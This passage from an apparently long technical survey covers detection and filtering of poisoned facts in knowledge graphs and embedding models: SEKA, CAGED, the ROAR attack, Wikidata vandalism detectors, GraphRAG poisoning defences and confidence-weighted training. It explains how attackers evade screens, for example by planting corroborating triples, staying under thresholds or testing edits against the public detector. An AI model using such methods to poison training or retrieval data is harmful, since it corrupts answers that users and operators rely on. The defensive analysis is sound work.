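The defender could instead split the triples into ten parts and score each part with a model trained on the other nine, which takes ten training runs. This helps when several true facts agree about an entity, but not in Ana's case. If the true birthplace is left out, the false one alone places Ana at (8, 0) and the true one misses by 8, just as the false one does when it is left out.

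### Supporting paths

A path-based screen checks a triple by looking for other facts that connect its two entities. SEKA does this with Senaratne and colleagues' Corroborative Path Rank Algorithm. It adapts the Path Rank Algorithm, a link prediction method that estimates how likely a random walk from the head is to end at the tail, but records only whether each path exists.

For every triple, the algorithm collects all paths of one or two steps from the head to the tail. It also records "half paths", which show whether the same head and relation occur with a different tail. Each triple becomes a row in a table and each kind of path becomes a column, with a 1 in the cell if the triple has that kind of path and a 0 if it doesn't. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method for finding outliers, then draws a boundary around most of the rows. The triples furthest outside the boundary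 are the most suspicious.

Suppose an attacker plants (Ana, citizen_of, Italy) in the invented graph. The table shows the relevant columns.

| Triple | citizen_of | born_in | born_in, then city_in | Same head and relation, other tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ben, citizen_of, Italy) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (Chie, citizen_of, Japan) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (Ana, citizen_of, Italy), planted alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
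| (Ana, citizen_of, Italy), planted with (Ana, born_in, Turin) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (Ana, born_in, Lyon), after the second plant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (Ana, born_in, Turin), after the second plant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ben's birthplace is in Italy and Chie's is in Japan, so a two-step path supports each of their citizenships. Ana's path leads through Lyon to France, so it does not support the planted triple. That triple would be an outlier in a graph where thousands of people's citizenships have this support.

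The attacker can remove this difference by adding one more triple, (Ana, born_in, Turin), which makes the row for Ana's false citizenship identical to Ben's. The only remaining sign is that Ana has two birthplaces, and the half-path column marks both the same way. The attack in *MaSS* uses only such paths, because the model infers the false citizenship from them.

Gaps in the graph make false triples harder to detect. Niu, Li and Lin (2025), in *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, report that 60% of the people in DBpedia have no recorded birthplace and 75% of those in Freebase have no nationality. If an attacker adds a false birthplace for someone who has none recorded, it doesn't conflict with an existing entry. Where most true citizenships lack a supporting path, the lack of one doesn't make a false citizenship stand out.

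SEKA's running time depends mainly on building the table. It took 56 minutes on FB15k-237 and 232 minutes on the largest graph tested, taken from Wikidata. Paths must be limited to two steps because the number of possible paths grows rapidly with their length. Training time for the support vector machine grows with the square of the number of triples, so that step would take about a hundred times as long on a graph ten times as large.

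### Two views of the same triple

CAGED, the system presented in *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* (2022), uses a neural network to estimate how well a triple fits its surroundings. It first builds two new graphs from the same data, in which each triple is a node. For example, one graph could link triples that share a head, and the other could link triples that share a tail.

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) explains the remaining steps of CAGED. A graph neural network computes a vector for each triple in each of the two views, while a special component reduces the influence of triples that look wrong. Training pulls the two vectors of the same triple together through contrastive learning and also fits a translation-based embedding model similar to TransE. A true triple should have consistent surroundings, so its two vectors should end up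 closer together than those of a false triple. CAGED combines the closeness of the two vectors with the embedding model's score into one confidence value per triple.

CAGED needs no labelled errors, but the defender has to train a second, more complex network over the whole graph. It outperformed earlier detectors on three real graphs, but its advantage depends on the kind of error. With 5% false triples added to FB15k-237 and WN18RR, both CAGED and plain TransE detected random replacements well, but did much worse when the false entity already occurred with the same relation elsewhere in the graph.

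### Classifiers and language models

If an operator has facts known to be correct, a program can learn from them directly. In *Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph Improvement with Graph Neural Networks*, Dasgupta, Piplai and colleagues trained a network to take a partly wrong graph of malware facts and score every possible relation between two entities from 0 to 1. The operator can then filter out relations with low scores. The main difficulty is collecting the correct facts, which go out of date in cybersecurity, since a software update that stopped an attack in 2015 may no longer do so.

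A language model can check a triple against what it learned from its own training text. The defender gives it the names and descriptions of the two entities, perhaps with some neighbouring facts, and asks whether the statement is true. Unlike the other screens, it could use facts missing from the graph, such as that Ana was born in Lyon. Checking FB15k-237 would take 272,115 queries, or a little over three days at one per second, although the defender could run many at once. The check would help least with entities and events that are obscure or newer than the model's training data, and new malware is usually both.

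A language model used to screen triples may accept a false statement because similar statements are often true. Dasgupta and colleagues mention fake threat reports that were written by a language model and that experts believed were real. They left such reports out of their study because the claims in them may well be correct in general and wrong only in the particular case. Defenders should therefore test a language model on false statements of this kind before using it as a screen.

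### How researchers tested the detectors

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing which triples are false, so researchers usually create the false ones themselves. Senaratne and colleagues corrupted 10% of the triples in four graphs and compared SEKA with SDValidate, PaTyBRED and KGTtm. PaTyBRED trains classifiers on paths and entity types, and KGTtm combines evidence about the entities, the relation and the graph as a whole. Each cell in the table shows precision, then recall.

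| Graph | SDValidate | PaTyBRED | KGTtm | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO-1 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| DSKG | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Wikidata | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| KBpedia | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.81 |

Precision and recall are nearly equal in almost every cell, which can happen only if a detector flags about as many triples as there are false ones. A real defender does not know how many false triples the graph contains.

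The share of false triples matters even more. At its YAGO-1 rates, SEKA would find 92 of the 100 false triples in a set of 1,000 and wrongly flag about 8 of the 900 true ones. An attacker might instead plant 100 false triples in a graph of 996,000, the size of the cybersecurity graph in the ROAR study. At the same rates, SEKA would still find 92 of them, but it would also flag almost 8,900 true triples, so its precision would drop from 92% to about 1%.

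Extraction errors are much more common than planted facts. Dasgupta and colleagues report that their group's earlier program identified relations with over 80% accuracy in well-behaved texts, but with accuracy as low as 50% for some relations in text from open sources. A screen can therefore be very useful for removing extraction errors but nearly useless for finding a hundred planted facts.

Senaratne and colleagues also ran SEKA on the four graphs without adding any errors and examined its top 100 findings in each. In YAGO-1 it found contradictions, such as two triples that made Marla Maples both the wife and the mother of Donald Trump. Only 5 of the 100 findings there were simply wrong links between entities. In DSKG, a graph of research datasets, 73 of the 100 were entities with unusually few or unusually many facts, which the paper lists as needing no correction. Simple rules found 58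 of SEKA's top 100 in YAGO-1, 79 in Wikidata and all 100 in DSKG. This comparison favours SEKA because it omits errors that the rules found and SEKA missed.

The false triples in these tests are also easier to find than ones planted by an attacker. Dasgupta and colleagues made some of theirs by swapping in random entities, for example changing the target of the Pegasus spyware from Android to Windows. *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* calls such swaps unrealistic and gives (Bruce_Lee, place_of_birth, Chinatown) as an example of a real error, in which all three parts are closely related. Lee was born in San Francisco's Chinatown, so the triple is false only if the entity stands for a different Chinatown.

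Planted triples are even harder to detect than random swaps, because the attacker chooses them for their effect and can reject any that look odd. A detector's results on random swaps are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against an attack such as the one in *MaSS*. The ROAR study is more informative because it tested a filter on triples from its own attack.

### The ROAR attack

Xi and colleagues studied systems that answer compound questions, such as which vulnerability an attacker is probably exploiting, given several observations. These systems use embeddings much as link prediction does. The model starts from the entities named in the question, applies a learned transformation for each relation, combines the outputs and returns the entities whose vectors are closest to the result.

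The study built a cybersecurity graph with 178,000 entities and 996,000 facts and a medical graph with 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts, and also used Freebase and WordNet benchmarks. The attacker has 70% of the facts in the cybersecurity graph and 50% in the others. The attacker knows what type of embedding the system uses, but not its training questions or exact network.

The attacker chooses a trigger, such as any vulnerability question that mentions Google Chrome, and a wrong answer for the system to give. The attacker trains a substitute model on the partial graph and moves the vectors of Chrome and its neighbours until questions with the trigger lead to the wrong answer. A penalty keeps the answers to other questions the same. The attacker then lists plausible facts to add about these entities, ranks them by how well they fit the moved vectors, and plants the best-fitting ones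 (100 by default).

Planting facts raised the share of Chrome questions with the wrong answer in the top five from 5% to 55%. The share of other vulnerability questions with a correct answer in the top five fell by only one percentage point, so an operator who monitored overall accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

### What filtering achieved

To counter the attack, Xi and colleagues scored every fact by how well it fitted the trained vectors and removed the worst 10% or 30%. The table shows that this reduced accuracy on questions the attacker did not target. The first column of figures gives the attack's success without a filter, and the others give the share of untargeted questions with a correct answer in the top five.

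| Questions | Attack success, no filter | Correct, 0% removed | Correct, 10% removed | Correct, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Freebase | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

For vulnerability questions, raising the share of facts removed from 10% to 30% lowered the attack's success by 0.23. If removing 10% did not help the attacker, success was therefore between 0.23 and 0.55 at 10% and at most 0.32 at 30%. In the 2021 version of the study, removing up to 10% of facts reduced the attack's success only slightly.

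The filter was also less effective when the attacker combined planted facts with misleading evidence in the questions, because removing facts leaves that evidence in place. To counter the misleading evidence, the researchers tried training on attacked questions.

The filter does poorly partly because it uses the same formula as the attack to measure how well a fact fits a set of vectors. The attacker picks facts that fit the vectors they want training to produce, and the filter keeps facts that fit the vectors training actually produced. The closer the trained vectors are to the ones the attacker wants, the better the planted facts score.

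The filter is also very imprecise. Removing 10% of the cybersecurity graph deletes about 99,600 facts. Even if these included all 100 planted ones, 99.9% of the deleted facts would be genuine. A reviewer who checked 100 a day would need more than two and a half years to check them all.

### Choosing how much to remove

These figures allow a defender to work out when a stricter filter is worthwhile. Going from 10% to 30% in the cybersecurity graph prevents 0.23 successful attacks per targeted question and loses 0.21 correct answers per ordinary question. Let p be the share of questions that the attacker targets, and let c be the harm of a successful attack divided by the harm of a missing correct answer. Leaving aside any effect on the correct answers to targeted questions, the stricter filter is worthwhile if

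0.23 · p · c > 0.21 · (1 − p)

The ratio c must be more than about 90 if 1% of questions are targets, or more than about 8 if 10% are. An operator whose analysts double-check every answer would be unlikely to accept a ratio of 90, but one whose system blocks network traffic automatically might.

The same calculation applies to removing the first 10%, which loses 0.07 correct answers per ordinary question. When 1% of questions are targeted and c is 90, this removal is worthwhile only if it lowers the attack's success by at least 0.08. The 2021 study found only a slight reduction, which suggests that the removal might not meet this threshold.

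A defender can get such figures for another graph by planting simulated poison, filtering at several levels such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, retraining each time, and measuring both attack success and accuracy. The small levels matter most, because an attacker's 100 facts make up only a tiny part of the graph. Each level also needs a random-deletion control to test whether the filter detects poison better than chance.

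Removing triples does not always reduce accuracy. Senaratne and colleagues trained three embedding models on benchmark graphs after deleting the triples that SEKA flagged. On FB15k-237, MRR rose from 0.29 to 0.40 for TransE and from 0.34 to 0.35 for RotatE. They do not report how many triples they deleted or whether these included test triples, whose removal would have made the test easier.

At least one figure in the same comparison must be wrong. For RotatE on FB15k after random deletion, the paper reports an MRR of 0.79 and a Hits@10 of 0.62. If only 62% of the correct answers rank in the top ten, the MRR cannot exceed about 0.65, even if all of those rank first and the rest rank eleventh. The reported improvements therefore need an independent check.

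An operator can also set the threshold by the number of triples that people have time to review. SEKA works this way and flags 100 triples by default. Since a reviewer confirms each deletion, false alarms waste time but do not remove true facts. This works only if the planted triples are near the top of the list. The operator can instead keep doubtful triples and give them less weight in training.

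### Why sparse graphs lose more

Xi and colleagues concluded that filtering may not suit sparse graphs. Of the three graphs in the ROAR table, the cybersecurity graph has about 6 facts per entity, the Freebase graph 41 and the medical graph 66, by the study's counts. Removing 10% of the facts reduced the number of correct answers by 7% on the cybersecurity graph, 6% on Freebase and 3% on the medical graph. With 30% removed, the losses tracked density less clearly, and Freebase lost the largest share. In the 2021 study, removing up to 10% slightly reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity graph and slightly improved it on a dense graph of drugs, genes and diseases.

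A filter can remove every triple about an entity, and the model's answers about that entity are then close to guesses. This is more likely for entities with few triples. If a filter removed 30% of all triples at random, an entity with one triple would have a 30% chance of losing it. An entity with two triples would have a 9% chance of losing both, and one with four would have a 0.8% chance of losing all of them. This would almost never happen in UMLS, where the average entity appears nearly a hundred times.

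A filter based on plausibility does worse than removing triples at random. A model learns little about an entity with few triples, so those triples tend to score badly together and the filter removes them together, even though they may be true. Memariani and colleagues found that, in sparse graphs, triples with low scores are also often the ones whose corruption does the most damage.

A defender could turn off automatic deletion for entities that appear in fewer than, say, four triples. This would keep rare but true facts, but it would also keep false triples that an attacker adds to poorly connected entities, whose embeddings are the easiest to shift. In the invented graph, Ana would be exempt, and the false birthplace would stay. Sending the flagged triples of such entities to a reviewer avoids both problems if there are few enough to check. WN18RR would have a great many, because its average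 entity appears in only four to five triples.

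## Checking edits and queries as they arrive

The screens described so far process a whole graph at once. Wikidata receives several edits a second, so its operators also need checks that handle one edit at a time. Anyone who serves a model may also want to check a query before returning the answer. How fast a check must be depends on what it is meant to prevent.

### Three deadlines

| Deadline | Time available | What a check can prevent | Checks that fit |
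|---|---|---|---|
| Before the graph admits an edit | about a second, if an editor is waiting | anyone seeing or using the false triple | type rules, the current model's plausibility score, a small language model |
| Before the next retraining | hours to weeks | the model learning from the false triple | all of the above, plus SEKA, CAGED, large language models and human review |
| Before the model answers a query | usually under a second | a user acting on a wrong answer | a checksum of the stored vectors, a comparison with an older model's answer |

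For poisoning, the retraining deadline matters most, because a planted triple does not affect the model until it is retrained. But if the operator updates the vectors after every edit, the admission and retraining deadlines are the same.

The advantage of checking a triple on arrival, rather than later in bulk, is that the current model has not yet learned from it. After retraining, Lyon and Kyoto scored equally as Ana's birthplace, but with the old vectors Lyon fits exactly and Kyoto misses by 8. The check requires evaluating the scoring formula only once.

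This check has weaknesses. True but surprising facts also score badly, new entities have no vector to score, and an attacker can stay under the threshold. If the operator rejects triples that miss by more than 5, (Ana, born_in, Turin) is accepted because it misses by 4. By the same arithmetic as before, retraining then puts Ana at (2, 0), where France and Italy score equally well as her country of citizenship.

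Defenders have fewer options at query time, when poisoning may already have affected the embeddings. A checksum recorded after training will reveal a later perturbation of the embeddings, but not poisoning, because the poisoned vectors are the ones that training produced. An operator could keep last month's model and flag queries on which it disagrees with the current one, such as a query that used to return France and now returns Italy. This would also flag answers that changed because of genuine updates.

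### Vandalism detection on Wikidata

Most evidence about checking live edits comes from Wikidata, where the usual problem is vandalism. In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got the pop song "Despacito" because someone had vandalized the country's entry.

*Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) introduced WDVD, the first machine-learning vandalism detector for the site. Of its 47 features, 27 describe the content of an edit, such as its characters, words, relation and tail entity, and 20 describe its context, such as the editor's reputation and location. The Wikimedia Foundation's later system, ORES, uses 14 features. It relies mainly on facts about the editor, with a few simple content signals such as whether the edit changes a person's gender or date of birth.

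A 2017 competition tested such detectors on 10.4 million edits that the entrants had never seen, and their software had to score each edit in near real time. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, report that the best entry reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.947, meaning that a random vandal edit had a 94.7% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a random good one. The area under its precision–recall curve, roughly its average precision across all levels of recall, was only 0.458. The two figures differ so much because vandalism is so rare that even a small share of the good edits outnumbers all the bad ones.

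The newest detector, Graph2Text, comes from Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*. It turns every change into text so that one language model can read them all:

1. A program compares the entry before and after the edit and lists what the editor inserted, removed or changed.
2. It replaces Wikidata's identifiers with English names and adds a prefix for the type of change.
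3. A version of BERT, a small language model trained on about 100 languages, scores each change for vandalism, and the program averages the scores.
4. A set of decision trees combines this average with facts about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account, and gives the probability that someone will revert the edit.

The researchers trained it on edits from September 2021 onwards and tested it on the last three months of a two-year period. The table compares it with ORES and with two reduced versions of itself. The last three columns give the share of edits that reviewers would have to read, starting with the most suspicious, to find 70%, 90% or 99% of the vandalism.

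| Detector | AUC | 70% found | 90% found | 99% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.859 | 6% | 12% | 55% |
| Editor and edit data only | 0.880 | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| Content only | 0.876 | 7% | 18% | 40% |
| Graph2Text | 0.924 | 4% | 9% | 29% |

An experienced editor also labelled a sample of the edits by hand. On the 755 clear cases, Graph2Text scored 0.932 and ORES 0.885.

These figures are weak evidence about planted facts. Both studies label an edit as vandalism only if someone else undid it, so vandalism that nobody noticed counts as good. Heindorf and colleagues estimate that their data contain about 800,000 unnoticed vandal edits, compared with about 200,000 that editors rolled back. An attacker who wants to poison a model will try to make edits that go unnoticed. In addition, about half of the rolled-back edits changed names and descriptions, which most KGE models don't use.

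The users who made these edits also differ from a poisoner. About 96,000 users made the rolled-back edits, roughly two each, which looks more like casual vandalism than a campaign. Neither study tested edits aimed at a KGE model. Trokhymovych and colleagues mention that publishing their code and data could help attackers design edits that evade detection, but they did not test this.

### What it takes to keep up with the stream

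Wikimedia put Graph2Text into service in November 2025 under the name Wikidata Revert Risk. Its engineers aimed to return 90% of scores within 500 milliseconds, according to *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* on Wikimedia Phabricator, their public task log. In a test with two simulated users, the average was 568 milliseconds. Under a heavier load, the slowest tenth of the first successful replies took about 5.7 seconds or more, and 15% of the requests in one run failed, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. After the engineers rearranged the software, a server with eight processors could score 6.4 edits a second at about the target speed. The service would have needed 56 processors to reach the required 42 edits a second, and it later moved to graphics processors.

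Since 15 July 2026 the model has scored Wikidata's live edits, which arrive at about five a second, with peaks of about 12. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions*, the median reply took 0.4 seconds before the launch. After the launch, 95% of replies took no more than about 2 seconds and 99% no more than about 3. The team behind Wikimedia's commercial data service, which uses the same servers, complained of slower replies, and in August the engineers added a third copy of the model.

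Even at this speed, the check misses the admission deadline, because it looks up each edit by a number that Wikidata assigns only when the edit is saved. Readers can therefore see a vandal edit before the model has scored it. The score still meets the retraining deadline.

The logs also record two ways in which a deployed check can be weaker than the published one. When engineers first rebuilt Graph2Text for the live service, its AUC on the hand-labelled edits fell from 0.934 to 0.899, partly because the new code left out the name of the entry being edited. The researchers found the errors by rerunning their own test, and the corrected version matched the original. The second weakness is deliberate: Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata* specifies that the commercial service waits for a score only until a set time limit and publishes the edit without one if the check fails.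 That is sensible for a news feed, but a defender who relied on it would admit any edit that arrived while the server was overloaded. A training pipeline can hold back unscored edits because no user is waiting for them.

### Facts with dates

Vandalism detectors judge an edit partly by its author, while researchers who study temporal knowledge graphs, in which each fact has a date, judge it by what the graph already contains. *Online Detection of Anomalies in Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Interpretability* (Zhang, Ying and Shao, 2024) presents AnoT, a system that checks facts this way as they arrive.

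AnoT first sorts entities into categories by the relations they take part in, so entities that were born somewhere and play for a team share a category. It then replaces the entities in each fact with their categories, so a fact about Obama winning the Nobel Peace Prize becomes the rule (PERSON, win, PRIZE). Links between rules record the usual order of events, such as a nomination before a win. AnoT chooses which rules to keep using the minimum description length principle, which favours the set that gives the shortest description of the whole graph.

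A new fact gets two scores. The static score is

1 / (number of known facts explained by the rules that the new fact matches)

so a fact that matches rules covering 500 known facts scores 0.002, and one that matches a rule covering only four scores 0.25. Higher is more suspicious. The temporal score works similarly but counts evidence from earlier events. If a graph says that someone won a prize, AnoT looks for the nomination, and if that is missing, for whatever usually precedes a nomination. An updater adds accepted facts and any new rules they support, and a monitor calls for a full rebuild when the rules explain new facts worse than they explained the old ones.

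The researchers built the rules from the earliest 60% of each dataset's time span and tested them on the last 30%. They made false facts by swapping in random entities, relations or dates. The table gives AnoT's precision and its longest building time.

| Dataset | Facts | Precision, wrong entity or relation | Precision, wrong date | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS 14 | 90,730 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 11 min |
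| ICEWS 05-15 | 461,329 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 30 min |
| YAGO 11k | 161,540 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 1.4 min |
| GDELT | 3,419,607 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 39 min |

Judging by the F-scores in the same results, which combine precision and recall, AnoT found between 58% and 89% of the facts with a wrong entity or relation. For wrong dates in GDELT, the paper reports a precision of 0.71 and an F-score of 0.786. One of these figures must be an error, because at that precision the F-score could not exceed 0.754 even if AnoT found every false fact.

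The building times easily meet a retraining deadline, and scoring a new fact takes only a short search through the rules. The main doubt is about the false facts, because the static score, like a type check, cannot distinguish Kyoto from Lyon as Ana's birthplace. AnoT cannot detect an attacker who keeps to the usual categories and order of events. The updater might even help such an attacker, because it counts accepted false facts as evidence for later ones.

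Detectors do much worse when the false facts are less random. *SERAG* (Moncla, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to write false political events using only entities and relations that had appeared in the news on the same day. Its detector combines a score based on the names in a triple with one based on the triple's neighbours in the graph. When trained on 18 days of events and tested on later ones, with one false fact in ten, the detector had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.39. On a random split of the same 30 days, its precision was 0.31 and its recall 0.45. Three rival detectors also did worse on later days than on the random split, so a test that mixes past and future events makes a detector look better than it would be on a live stream.

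GPT-4.1 had instructions to make the events implausible. A poisoner would aim for the opposite, and the results would probably be worse still.

### The alert load

Suppose that a graph receives 100,000 edits a day and 0.1% of them, or 100, are malicious. This is close to Wikidata's situation in 2017, when *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017) put human edits at over 6,000 an hour and the malicious share at 0.1% to 0.2%. A detector that catches 95% of malicious edits and wrongly flags 1% of good ones gives

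95 true alerts + 999 false alerts = 1,094 alerts

and only about 9% of them are real. At two minutes per alert, checking them takes 36 hours of work a day, or between four and five full-time reviewers.

No detector described here is that good. Reviewers using Graph2Text have to read 9% of edits to find 90% of the vandalism. Some of that 9% is vandalism, so the false alarm rate is between about 4% and 9%, depending on how common vandalism was in the test. SERAG's results on later days imply a false alarm rate of about 12%. The table applies these rates to the same 100,000 edits.

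| Detector | Malicious edits caught | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 95 | 1% | 1,094 | 9% |
| Graph2Text | 90 | 4–9% | 4,100–9,100 | 1–2% |
| SERAG | 39 | 12% | 12,000 | 0.3% |

A quarantine queue keeps flagged edits away from the model until someone has checked them, though it does not reduce the number of alerts. It need not delay editors, because the public graph can show an edit at once while the edit is held back from the copy used for training. Holding edits also lets a reviewer compare related ones, such as a false birthplace and a false citizenship that support each other and may look suspicious only when seen together.

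The queue needs a rule for releasing edits that reviewers don't get to. If reviewers can check 500 of the 1,094 alerts a day, the backlog after 30 days is about 17,800 edits, of which some 16,000 are genuine facts that the model lacks. Releasing edits automatically after a week clears the backlog, but then an attacker only has to wait. The detector also misses five malicious edits a day, which never enter the queue. Over a month that makes 150, more than the 100 facts that the ROAR attack by Xi and colleagues planted by default.

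Editor reputation helps reviewers decide which alerts to check first. Suppose new and anonymous accounts make 10,000 of the 100,000 edits. The table shows the hypothetical detector's results when these accounts make 80 of the 100 malicious edits, and when they make only 20.

| Who makes the malicious edits | Alerts on new accounts | Of these, real | Alerts on established accounts | Of these, real |
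|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly new accounts | 175 | 76 | 919 | 19 |
| Mostly established accounts | 119 | 19 | 975 | 76 |

In the first case, one reviewer could check the 175 alerts on new accounts in six hours and find 76 of the 100 malicious edits. In the second case, the same policy would find 19. Ordinary vandals fit the first case fairly well. On Wikidata, treating every anonymous edit as vandalism gives an AUC of 0.76. A patient attacker can build a good record with a few months of harmless edits and move into the second case.

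Relying on reputation also hurts honest newcomers, who are more likely to leave if others revert their edits. Graph2Text flags anonymous edits at 4.4 times the rate of registered users' edits, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. The version that looks only at content lowers this to 2.1. It is less accurate overall, but it may be the better choice against poisoning because using an old account doesn't help an attacker.

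### Hiding or rounding the scores

The defences so far check what enters the graph. An operator can also limit how much of the model's output users can see, because an attacker can use plausibility scores to choose which triples to corrupt.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help against the attack by Memariani and colleagues, because the attack uses only the order of the scores across all training triples. For example, many services use a sigmoid function to convert raw scores to values between 0 and 1. If three triples have raw scores of 7.2, 3.1 and −0.5, the converted scores are 0.999, 0.957 and 0.378. The order is the same, so the attacker sorts the triples into the same bands.

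Rounding can remove some of the order by creating ties, but it has to be very coarse to help. A service that reported only which tenth of the ranking a triple falls into would still give the attacker the ten bands that the attack uses. With three levels, the attacker would learn only which third the triple falls into.

Returning a ranked list of answers without scores hides more, because the list shows how entities compare within one query but not how a triple about Ana compares with one about Ben. Limiting queries also slows the attack. To replace 2% of the training triples in FB15k-237, all from one band, an attacker has to find 5,442 triples in that band. About one triple in ten belongs to it, so this takes about 54,000 score queries, or 54 days at 1,000 a day.

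None of this stops an attacker who trains a substitute model. Memariani and colleagues took all their scores from a substitute and never queried a deployed model, so hiding the deployed model's scores would not have changed their results. Hiding scores is therefore most useful when the graph is private. On a public graph, it mainly inconveniences honest users, who can no longer use the scores to judge how far to trust an answer.

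### A query-time check for language models

GraphRAG systems answer questions by retrieving part of a knowledge graph and giving it to a language model. Poisoned documents can add false entities and relations to the graph, and so to the model's input. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a check called Hop-wise Guard that runs between retrieval and answering.

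The check splits a question into steps. "Which country was Ana born in?" might become "Which city was Ana born in?" followed by "Which country is that city in?" It looks for signs of poisoning at each step, removes suspect entities and relations from the retrieved material, and adds back only the evidence needed to fill the gaps. In tests on multi-step questions, it recovered much of the accuracy lost to poisoning.

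The repair does not work for a KGE model, which retrieves no triples when it answers. If Ana's vector has moved to (4, 0), the model will keep returning Italy after someone deletes the false birthplace, until the operator retrains it or removes the triple's effect in some other way. Splitting the question could still help with the compound queries that ROAR attacks. A system could compare the model's answer at each step with the triples in the graph, but it could not do this where triples are missing, and the model's purpose is to predict missing triples.

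### Which combinations researchers have measured

The table sets out which deadline each check faced and what kind of false information it had to find.

| Check | Deadline in the test | False information | Speed reported | Effect on a poisoned KGE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 competition entries | soon after saving | real vandalism | near real time | not measured |
| Graph2Text | soon after saving, now on live edits | real vandalism | median 0.4 s | not measured |
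| AnoT | arrival, on replayed data | random swaps and wrong dates | building in under 40 min | not measured |
| SERAG | none, but tested on later days | implausible events by GPT-4.1 | no | not measured |
| Plausibility filter, Xi and colleagues | before retraining | ROAR's planted facts | one extra training run | measured |
| Hop-wise Guard | before an answer | poisoned documents | no | does not apply |

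The checks that work on arriving edits have never been tested against an attack designed for a KGE model, and the one filter that has been tested this way works in bulk. The table doesn't include the attacks in *MaSS* or by Bhardwaj and colleagues. It also doesn't include attackers who know the detector, though they are a realistic threat on Wikidata. Wikimedia publishes the Revert Risk model for anyone to download, so an attacker can score a draft edit in private and reword it until it passes.

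Most of the material for a better test already exists. A researcher could replay two years of Wikidata edits, insert planted triples from several attacks, retrain a KGE model every month with and without the detector, and compare the models' answers. The replay would also show how many good edits the detector held back, and whether it flagged enough of the planted triples before each retraining to protect the attacker's targets.

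## Giving doubtful triples less weight in training

Bulk screens and live checks both leave an operator with many doubtful triples, most of them true. Deleting them all would lose facts, and training on them as usual would give an attacker full influence. Many researchers have tried keeping the doubtful triples but letting them move the vectors less. They have mostly tested this on false triples scattered at random, not on ones planted by an attacker.

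### A weight in the loss

A confidence-weighted loss multiplies each triple's margin loss by a number C, usually between 0 and 1:

C(h, r, t) · max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r′, t′))

In the invented graph, training compares the planted triple (Ana, born_in, Kyoto) with its corrupted copy (Ana, born_in, Turin). With the old vectors, squared distances and a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 64 − 16 = 49. Its slope with respect to Ana's horizontal position is −8, so one update with a learning rate of 0.05 moves Ana 0.4 units towards Kyoto. Multiplying the loss by C = 0.2 reduces it to 9.8 and the move to 0.08 units.

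Over a whole training run, the ratio between the weights matters more than their size. Suppose we again leave out corrupted triples, and give the true birthplace weight 1 and the false one weight w. Ana settles at a horizontal position of 8w/(1 + w). With w = 0.2 this is 1.33, and the model still answers France, which is 1.33 units from the predicted point, while Italy is 2.67 units away. France ranks above Italy as long as w is below one third. But if both birthplaces have weight 0.2, Ana ends up at (4, 0), as she would without weights.

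AEKE, a method described in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*, multiplies the training triple's distance by C but not the corrupted triple's. In the same example, 1 + 0.2 × 64 − 16 is negative, so the loss is zero and the planted triple has no effect on that update.

### Learning the weights during training

*Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced confidence-aware knowledge representation learning (CKRL), which learns the weights and the vectors together. Every triple starts with a local confidence of 1, and training repeatedly compares it with corrupted copies. In the settings that worked best, a triple's confidence falls by 10% each time it fails to beat a copy by the required margin and rises by 0.0001, up to a maximum of 1, each time it succeeds.

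Each failure lowers a triple's confidence much more than a success raises it. Sixteen failures bring the confidence below 0.2, and at full confidence it takes 1,000 successes to make up for one failure. The model learns triples about rare entities slowly, so a true one could also lose most of its weight.

CKRL can also use path confidence, which measures how well other facts connect a triple's head to its tail in at most two steps. CKRL sends one unit of an imaginary resource out from the head, divides it equally wherever the path forks, and records how much reaches the tail. It then multiplies this amount by how often entity pairs connected by the same kind of path also have the triple's relation.

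To test CKRL, Xie and colleagues added false triples to FB15k, equal to 10%, 20% or 40% of the true ones. They made each false triple by replacing an entity in a true one with another that already occurred in the same position with the same relation, so type checks would not catch it. TransE's Hits@10 was 64.7% on the clean graph and fell to 59.8%, 56.3% and 51.8% as the share of false triples rose. CKRL with local confidence alone reached 61.8%, 59.5% and 56.9%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss at each level. Adding path confidence helped CKRL find false triples but did not improve link prediction.

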